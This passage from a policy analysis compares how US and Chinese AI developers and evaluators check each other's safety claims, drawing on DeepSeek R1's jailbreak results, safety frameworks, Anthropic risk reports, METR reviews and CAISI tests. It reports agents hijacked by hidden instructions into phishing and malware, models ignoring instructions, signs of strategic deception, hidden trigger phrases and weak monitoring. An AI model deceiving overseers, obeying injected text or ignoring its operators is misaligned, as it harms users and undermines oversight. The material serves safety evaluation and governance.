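| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.6 | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| OpenAI o1 | 93.6 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
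| GPT-4o | 92.2 | 22.0 | 17.1 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.3 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 91.5 | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 96.3 | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 85.9 | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 95.0 | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |

Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of the jailbreak questions, by far the worst result in the table. The filter cut this to 4.3%, mainly by refusing almost everything. DeepSeek concluded that R1's safety was comparable to that of other leading models. This is reasonable for DeepSeek's own filtered service, but downloaded copies of R1 come without the filter. DeepSeek advised developers to add a similar one and printed its review instructions to help them, but someone who wants harmful answers won't take that advice.

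DeepSeek also wrote that open models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks than closed ones because they lack such filters. Its results only partly support this. Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, gave unsafe answers 29.7% of the time, slightly less often than the closed GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base as R1, gave unsafe answers 36.4% of the time without a filter. R1's own training probably made it much easier to manipulate.

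The model's visible reasoning may be part of the explanation. On HarmBench, one of the six public benchmarks, R1 without the filter scored 35.0% when the graders saw its reasoning and 58.0% when they saw only its final answers. With the filter and visible reasoning, it scored 89.3%. DeepSeek attributes the weak result to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. Copyright cannot be the whole problem, because on DeepSeek's own questions about illegal and criminal behaviour, the unfiltered model gave unsafe answers 28.9% of the time, more than any other model tested. The supplement describes R1 as performing "exceptionally well" on this subject, but that description fits only the filtered service, which gave unsafe answers 6.6% of the time.

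DeepSeek also used generous scoring for another test, in 50 languages. A safe answer earned five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none, so a model that refused every question would have scored 80%. R1 alone averaged 74.2%, which DeepSeek called "a moderate level of safety". With the filter it averaged 85.9%, compared with 88.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

An American reader might also disagree with DeepSeek about which answers are safe. In the filter's standards, DeepSeek instructs the reviewing model to enforce local laws and policies and prohibits teaching users to bypass network restrictions. Removing such advice may satisfy Chinese censorship rules as much as it prevents harm.

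Still, the 85.9% jailbreak figure makes the report more believable. A company interested only in good publicity would have had good reason to leave it out and publish just the filtered results. Outsiders with the weights could also have found the weakness themselves, which made it harder to hide.

### No test of dangerous capabilities

The safety report contains no dangerous-capability evaluation for cyberattacks or biological weapons. DeepSeek did ask R1 about cybercrime, one of its 28 test topics, and the filter's standards also cover hacking and the manufacture of "controlled biochemicals". But these tests check whether the model gives an improper answer, not how much that answer would help an attacker.

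The difference matters especially for an open-weight model, because a hostile user can retrain it to stop refusing. The danger then depends on how good the model is at tasks such as breaking into computer networks, and an evaluator can measure that only by giving it a realistic task and seeing how far it gets. US government evaluators later ran their own tests on DeepSeek's models.

DeepSeek may have carried out such evaluations privately. If it did, it missed a chance to report them in the publication where a foreign competitor would be most likely to look. The eight referees helped produce a fuller safety report but did not get an answer to the question that matters most to a rival government.

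### What peer review added

Tunstall supported peer review because, without a norm of sharing much of this work publicly, it becomes very hard to judge whether AI systems pose risks. Sun thought other companies should follow DeepSeek because rigorous review helps verify a model's validity and usefulness. Kambhampati said the company had "basically showed its hand", so that others could check and improve its methods.

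An AI governance researcher took a harsher view in a commentary for the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, and explained the reasons in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*. The main complaint is that the supplement gives the number of mathematics and programming problems DeepSeek used but omits their exact sources, how the company collected them, and whether copyright was an issue. The researcher compares this to a chemistry paper that leaves out the reagents. The commentary recommends independent audits and standard documentation for datasets.

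The researcher's criticism of the safety tests is less convincing as stated. The researcher said they were all "static" and so could not detect what malicious users would do, but DeepSeek's jailbreak test did imitate malicious users and found a very serious weakness. However, the test used a fixed set of tricks, whereas a determined attacker would study each refusal and try something new. The 4.3% figure for the filtered service may therefore be too optimistic.

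Both sides have a point, because R1's openness and the review served different purposes. Open weights let anyone test the model's behaviour, including people who distrusted both DeepSeek and *Nature*. The published method let other labs try the training on their own models, much as Princeton built its own tokamak after the Soviet results. Either check could have exposed a false claim without a journal's involvement. The referees pressed DeepSeek for information it had not volunteered, including the kinds of data it used and more about safety. They could then check the new material for gaps and contradictions, as a careful reader of ZETA's results might have done in 1958.

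The reviewers were much less able to check claims about the past, because neither the weights nor a written reply could prove what DeepSeek had paid for computing or left out of its training data. The review also covered only R1 and the experiments DeepSeek chose to describe, not any stronger model the company might have been building in the meantime.

DeepSeek gave up fairly little by agreeing to the review, since it had already released the weights and described its method in January. That earlier release had given away more. Sun said almost all the year's research on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. A company that keeps its weights secret would give up more by agreeing to a review. Referees could query its model through an ordinary customer account, but they would need special access to confirm which version they were testing or to examine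 how it worked.

A second frontier developer that has put its main model through journal review is hard to find. *中国数据生成团队，首次登上Nature期刊* (投资界, August 2026), a promotional article about a Hong Kong start-up, named DeepSeek and ModelBest as the Chinese model companies that had already published in leading *Nature*-family journals. ModelBest is known mainly for small models that run on phones and other devices, so its work is a poor guide to whether the largest developers would accept the same scrutiny.

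## Safety frameworks and risk reports published by US and Chinese developers

Referees questioned DeepSeek's paper about a model that was already public. Safety frameworks and risk reports partly cover work that outsiders cannot see. In a risk report, a company argues that its current models, including some unreleased ones, are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. American developers publish far more of both kinds of document than Chinese developers do.

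### Promises made in Seoul and in China

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris the following February. They also promised to say which risks they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among them. The UK government added more names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that several were Chinese, including MiniMax.

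Twelve companies kept their promise to publish a safety framework, and none of them is Chinese. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had all signed without publishing one. Mistral in France, Inflection in the United States and an institute in the United Arab Emirates had also signed without publishing. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published.

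Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of safety commitments in December 2024 through a national industry alliance. But a promise is of little use to a rival until the company publishes evidence that it kept it, and American companies have a patchy record on this too. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned eight promises from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies on their public evidence. The average score was 53%, with a range from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

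The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, and eleven of them scored zero. A zero meant that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still protect its weights and have good security reasons for not describing how. The same caution applies to Chinese companies that publish nothing.

### A Chinese framework and an American one

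The closest Chinese counterpart to an American company's framework comes from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institution, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework uses two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model crosses it should strengthen its safeguards and restrict deployment. If the model crosses a red line, which marks an intolerable risk, the developer should suspend deployment or development.

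In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, reports that the lab found biological and chemical risks in most of the models and signs of strategic deception in several. No model crossed a red line by the lab's own thresholds.

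Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose third version dates from February 2026. The company publishes risk reports under it, and the August 2026 edition covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and known and novel chemical and biological weapons. The two frameworks therefore share several of their main worries, so American and Chinese evaluators would not first have to argue over whether biological weapons or deceptive models belong on a list of risks.

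The frameworks differ more in what should happen when a test goes badly. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange about the third version of Anthropic's framework. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that it had abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also listed safety measures that had cost the company money, such as strict biological filters and a delay to its Mythos model.

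The Chinese framework has a firmer written rule about stopping than Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic wrote and has to apply itself. But the Chinese framework is advice from a research laboratory and a safety organisation to the companies that build most of China's leading models, and DeepSeek or Alibaba can ignore it.

Anthropic also revised its thresholds for automated research and novel weapons between its February and August reports. It listed the changes, so readers can at least ask about them. Stelling and colleagues found that some other developers had weakened commitments without explaining why. For example, xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds that were missing from the final version of August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

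### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the French non-profit SaferAI, compared the twelve published frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% if the company did not mention the subject to 100% if it left little room for improvement. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all the results.

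| Developer | Home country | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | US | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
| OpenAI | US | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| G42 | UAE | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| Meta | US | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 |
| Microsoft | US | 7 | 13 | 28 | 25 | 18 |
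| Amazon | US | 11 | 16 | 23 | 21 | 18 |
| xAI | US | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| Nvidia | US | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 16 |
| Magic | US | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Naver | South Korea | 7 | 7 | 8 | 18 | 10 |
| Cohere | Canada | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 8 |

The scores are percentages, and the four parts count equally, so Anthropic's total is (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4, or 34%. That total is for the policy in force before February 2026. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

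Scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, since nuclear engineers have had decades to develop theirs, but some gaps are still surprising. No company scored above 10% for having a process to discover kinds of risk it had not already thought of. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Companies also tended to write that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. A rival cannot tell from such wording what the company will do, or check later whether it kept its word.

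Several companies measure the risk from their models relative to what competitors have already released, which ties one country's standards to the other's. If a Chinese developer releases a dangerous open-weight model, an American developer that measures risk this way can argue that its own equally dangerous model adds little further risk. A Chinese developer could make the same argument after an American release.

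The ranking depends heavily on what the researchers chose to count. It placed Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues looked only at written frameworks, so a company could score higher or lower than its actual practices warrant. xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card.

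A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. All twelve documents are public, so a Chinese developer writing its first framework could copy those provisions without negotiating with anyone.

### Why Chinese developers publish less

Shanghai AI Lab is the clearest example of a Chinese developer that publishes dangerous-capability results, though a complete count of such developers is hard to find. DeepSeek's safety report on R1 contained no dangerous-capability evaluation, and none of the five Chinese companies that Stelling and colleagues named, including DeepSeek, had a published framework committing it to one.

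Lack of money is a poor explanation for the missing frameworks, since Magic and Cohere, both small companies, each published one and Alibaba, a much larger company, did not. It might explain some of the missing test results. In one kind of biological test, which is far more expensive than writing a policy, researchers with different levels of expertise work in a secure laboratory, and evaluators measure whether an AI model makes them faster or more accurate. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* argues that China lacks the technical infrastructure for measuring catastrophic risks, but the tests at Shanghai AI Lab show that at least one Chinese institution can do much of this work.

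Regulation probably explains more. According to the article, Beijing long gave priority to "content security", or preventing models from producing politically sensitive material, so companies concentrated on that. DeepSeek's instructions to its own filter fit this account. But official priorities have begun to widen. A framework that the Chinese authorities updated in September 2025 covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, self-replicating AI, and how open models can spread misuse. If regulation is the main cause, Chinese companies should start publishing more on these subjects as their regulators ask about them.

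Chinese companies may also test for dangerous capabilities without publishing the results, or they may not test at all. Outsiders can't easily tell which, and silence is weaker evidence against testing than it looks. In the earlier illustrative example, most labs published a report, so silence reduced a rival's confidence that a lab tests from 50% to 33%. Suppose that in China only 5% of labs that test publish a report, along with 2% of those that don't. Silence would then reduce the rival's confidence only to 49%, while a report would raise it to 71%, compared with 57% in the earlier example. On these invented figures, the first large Chinese company to publish a serious report would gain more credibility from it than an American company gains from its latest one.

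### What METR saw and the public did not

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covers February to July in 186 pages, is one of the most detailed that any developer has published. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, identifies two changes for the worse. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that one of its classifiers, which screen for dangerous material, had left a gap in protection against chemical and biological misuse for eleven months before the company noticed.

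Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* covers other admissions by Anthropic, including a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources had run unmonitored. Anthropic did not have to reveal all this. Such admissions make the rest of a developer's report more believable, and R1's very poor jailbreak score had the same effect.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, could compare the public report with a fuller private one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published their assessment on 20 October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called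 the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

A rival should care as much about why Anthropic judged the risk to be low as about the judgment itself. If the risk was low because the models were too weak to be dangerous, the reassurance lasts only until Anthropic builds a stronger one, whereas reassurance based on safeguards might carry over to a more powerful model.

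METR became more worried after reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. They led its reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its own models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but let it appear without redactions.

METR had much more access for a second review, on automated AI research, which examined how far Anthropic's models were speeding up the development of their successors. Such a speed-up could make dangerous abilities arrive before anyone was ready for them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed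 the company's early-warning threshold.

In the public version of its report, Anthropic said that using AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

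The public wording accurately described the central estimate, but it would mislead most readers. A reader who took it to mean a factor of about 1.5 would expect Anthropic to do a year's research in eight months. At a factor of 1.97, the same work would take just over six months, only about three days longer than at a factor of two.

In both reviews, the private evidence was less reassuring than the public version. One evaluator's two reviews of one company's report cannot establish a general rule, but a competitor would be sensible to discount the public version somewhat.

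With the second review, METR published a third document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In it, METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...".

That may be responsible as well as self-interested, since faster rivals would make the problem worse. Even so, a Chinese lab with only the public documents could conclude that Anthropic had a serious process for examining its risks, that the process had found faults, and that METR, an outside group with better information, thought the danger was low for the time being. The lab could not check METR's reasoning. It would also learn that Anthropic's research was accelerating, which in Ding's model is the kind of news that makes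 a rival speed up.

### Who could audit for both countries

Outside review has already changed what Anthropic publishes. METR (2026) found in May that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and then wrote an updated review that anticipated changes to the public version. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein of METR, who had inside access, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities.

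Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company could publish a general description of what its internal models do and which safeguards it uses, and share sensitive details only with trusted third parties. These details would include how it allocates its computing power, from which a competitor could infer that a new training run had begun. An auditor would review the confidential information and publish a conclusion.

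When an outside auditor checks a developer's safety claims, a rival's confidence in those claims depends on the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and the best current practice reaches only the first level. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. A foreign competitor would want the fourth level, but neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

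In October 2026 Anthropic expanded METR's access, giving six METR staff nearly the same use of internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and office space. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. It can still redact confidential facts, as it did in November.

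Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic's reports counts against the suspicion that it approves whatever it sees, but a reader in Beijing has less reason to give it the benefit of the doubt.

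Even moderate suspicion of an auditor makes a passed audit much weaker evidence that a lab is careful. Suppose a reader is 50% sure that a lab is careful, and that an honest auditor passes 90% of careful labs and 10% of careless ones. If the reader trusts the auditor to be honest, a pass should raise the reader's confidence to 90%. If the reader thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the auditor is too friendly and would pass any lab, a pass should raise it only to 70%.

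No existing auditor obviously suits both countries. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all American, as participants in the pilot assessment METR ran early in 2026. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* suggests that Britain's AI Security Institute could discuss risk management with each side. Anthropic and OpenAI have already let the institute attack non-public versions of their safeguards.

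The Soviet fusion case supports this idea only for reassuring the American side. The British team convinced Princeton because Britain was an American ally and the Soviet hosts were willing to let the team in. A British audit of DeepSeek might therefore reassure Washington if DeepSeek agreed to it. Reassuring Beijing about Anthropic or OpenAI would require an examiner Beijing trusted. American labs would be very reluctant to admit one, and Anthropic already does not sell its models to companies based in China.

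More modestly, each country's auditors could examine that country's labs under procedures that both sides had agreed on and could criticise. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" for the industry, modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies. A joint version could compare how the two countries' auditors work without seeing any lab's secrets. It would detect poor methods more easily than it would detect a national auditor covering for its own companies.

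Auditors may not yet have much to certify. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verification is premature because companies do not make structured claims about loss of control that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Alignment scores do not provide clean confirmation either, since training may simply have taught a model to do well on the test. Cotra would rather see more of the evidence made public so that researchers could work out what good evidence looks like. This is a strong objection to certificates of overall safety, but it applies less to factual claims, such as whether a company ran a particular test before release or how long a filter was faulty.

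### Reports backed by legal penalties

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally, and to send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from that use. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Such a penalty makes a report more credible because it falls mainly on companies that do not do what they wrote. Once the law requires a framework, a rival learns less from the fact that a company has one, but should have more reason to trust the promises in it.

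The maximum fine of $1 million is small for a frontier developer. If a company thought it had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the expected fine would be at most $100,000, about a third of what DeepSeek reported spending on R1's final training. Bad publicity might hurt the company more. Stelling and colleagues also note that the legal definition of a violation is still unclear, and a company can reduce its legal risk by promising only that it "may consider" doing something.

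## US and Chinese evaluators testing each other's released models

A government that doubts a foreign developer's reports can test the developer's released models itself. American evaluators have tested Chinese models since 2025, and Chinese evaluators have tested American ones. Neither needs the other country's permission, just as seismologists abroad did not need Soviet permission to record Soviet nuclear explosions.

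### CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

The main American evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese frontier models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025, compares DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4.

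CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, on almost every one. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also found an American model that performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less to use. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies this cheaper model as GPT-5-mini.

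The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested whether agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as email, would follow instructions that an attacker had hidden in something they read. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times more likely than American frontier models to do so. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. R1-0528 also responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. In a test of political content, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

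The jailbreak result was similar to the one DeepSeek had published in *Nature* less than two weeks earlier for R1 without its filter. The two tests used different model versions, questions and jailbreaks. Both reports are easier to believe because a Chinese developer and an American government agency separately found the same serious weakness.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the evaluation to promote American products. He said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

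That conclusion depended on which American model V3.1 was compared with. In a table of scores on eight of the benchmarks, which CAISI published in December 2025, V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the comparison, on six and lost on the two cybersecurity tests. It also beat Opus 4 on both mathematics tests. The choice of American models mattered for the political results too. MeriTalk's *CAISI report finds American AI dominates, DeepSeek lags* (2025) points out that CAISI left out xAI's Grok, which others had found to generate misinformation and hateful language.

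### The later American evaluations

CAISI published the December table with its evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI judged the model the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American ones. On the political test, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, so an evaluator who tested it only in English would have missed most of the agreement.

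In May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. To get this figure, CAISI gave each model a single ability score, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. The chance that model i solves task j is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated both from the results of many models on many tasks, then rescaled ability so that 400 points meant a tenfold difference in the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 14. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance.

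The "eight months" comes from matching V4 Pro with GPT-5, an older model of similar ability. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of only about two months, because they put V4 Pro level with newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Some of CAISI's scores show how the two accounts could differ:

| Benchmark | Available to the public? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
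| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | No | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |

V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on the science questions but scored 16 or 17 points lower on the two tests that its developers could not have seen in full. Contamination may explain some of this difference. Another possible reason is that the leading models all score about 90% or more on GPQA-Diamond, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not choose them to make DeepSeek look bad.

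CAISI, an American agency, also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, mainly to check that it was running the model correctly. But it showed that DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks gave too favourable a picture of the model.

The 2025 finding on cost no longer held. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model, on five of seven benchmarks.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. CAISI judged it to be as capable overall as an American model about six months older. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8.

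GLM-5.2 did better on security than DeepSeek had. None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it, and it refused most openly malicious cybersecurity requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. Z.ai had published no results on cyberattacks, hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI's report provided some of the missing information.

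CAISI then worked with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) to assess Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after the model's release and before its weights were due to be published. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result shows that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly protected company, but not that it could attack a well-defended one.

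Kimi K3 scored about 32% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploit-building. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the top American models averaged 76.2%. The assessment did not name those models, so the comparison is hard for a Chinese reader to check.

### Four examinations of GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the model's scores on ExploitBench and another cybersecurity test, and released the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Z.ai had reported no such scores for GLM-5.2, which CAISI tested on ExploitBench in July. The American tests may have encouraged Z.ai to report more, though it also had a better reason to do so because the new model was much stronger at cyberattacks.

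At least four outside groups then examined GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, one of Z.ai's competitors, also published their own tests. In these tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

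In tests by Irregular, an AI security research firm, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's strongest result for an openly available model, and that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

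A reader who distrusts Anthropic because it competes with Z.ai can therefore look at the other three. They used different tests, but each found that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at cyberattacks for an open-weight model or much better at them than its predecessor.

### Chinese tests of American models

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab tested American and Chinese models, and none crossed even the yellow line for cyberattacks. That finding was outdated a year later, when Kimi K3 could sometimes take over a simulated company network.

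Concordia AI tests models repeatedly, so its results are less likely to go out of date. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* introduces its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which launched with a report on the third quarter of 2025. The platform tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Concordia set it up partly because developers' own assessments follow no common standard and nobody independently verifies them. By May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* was reporting that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

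Chinese and American tests that use the same questions on the same version of a model are hard to find, but some findings can be compared. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit Concordia's view that safeguards against misuse were improving. The tests of GLM-5.3 a few months later suggest progress was uneven, even at a single company.

Shanghai AI Lab and CAISI also found reasons to worry about biological risks. But CAISI's test measured only whether GLM-5.2 answered and in how much detail, not whether its answers were correct, so it cannot confirm that the model would help someone make a weapon.

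The evaluators differ most in what they test. Concordia tracks loss of control, while CAISI's reports on Chinese models concentrate on capabilities, misuse and security. CAISI has also tested for Chinese political messages. Each side has thus looked most closely at risks that matter to its own government or researchers, and a rival may not find reassurance about other risks.

### What each kind of access reveals

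CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers, so Z.ai could not refuse the test, see the questions or substitute a better-behaved version. An evaluator with the weights can also study the model's inner workings.

Running the weights correctly takes care. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. A hostile examiner could make a model look worse by using poor settings. To guard against poor settings in its own tests, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published results.

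Evaluators also cannot tell from the weights how a model behaves on the developer's own service, which may add filters. CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with the developer's filters on, if there were any, and tested the Chinese models without filters. The comparison is fair for a business that plans to run GLM-5.2 itself, but less so for a customer of Z.ai's service. DeepSeek's own tests of R1 showed how much a filter can change the result.

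Closed American models are available only through their developers' services or approved cloud companies. Outside evaluators can see how the public version responds, but they usually cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. They also have to show their questions to the company, and the company can change the model between tests.

CAISI has better access to these models than a Chinese evaluator could expect. It tested the capabilities of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview using versions that are not available to the public, with the system-level safeguards switched off. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks, but its filter blocks two-thirds of the attempts. CAISI would measure 60%, while an evaluator using the public version would measure 20%. A Chinese evaluator might therefore conclude that American models are safer, or weaker,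 than their developers know them to be.

Evaluators can miss risks in a released model even when its weights are open. CAISI did not test versions of GLM-5.2 with the built-in safeguards removed, so its results understate how easily people could misuse it. A joint report by House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) warns that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect. For example, a model might follow a hidden instruction only when a user types a particular phrase, which a tester would be unlikely to guess.

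Access to released models doesn't help with evaluating unreleased ones. For those, Chinese labs can read Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews, while American labs have very little from DeepSeek or Z.ai. The American side can still learn more about its rivals' released models than the Chinese side can.

### Whether a hostile examiner can build confidence

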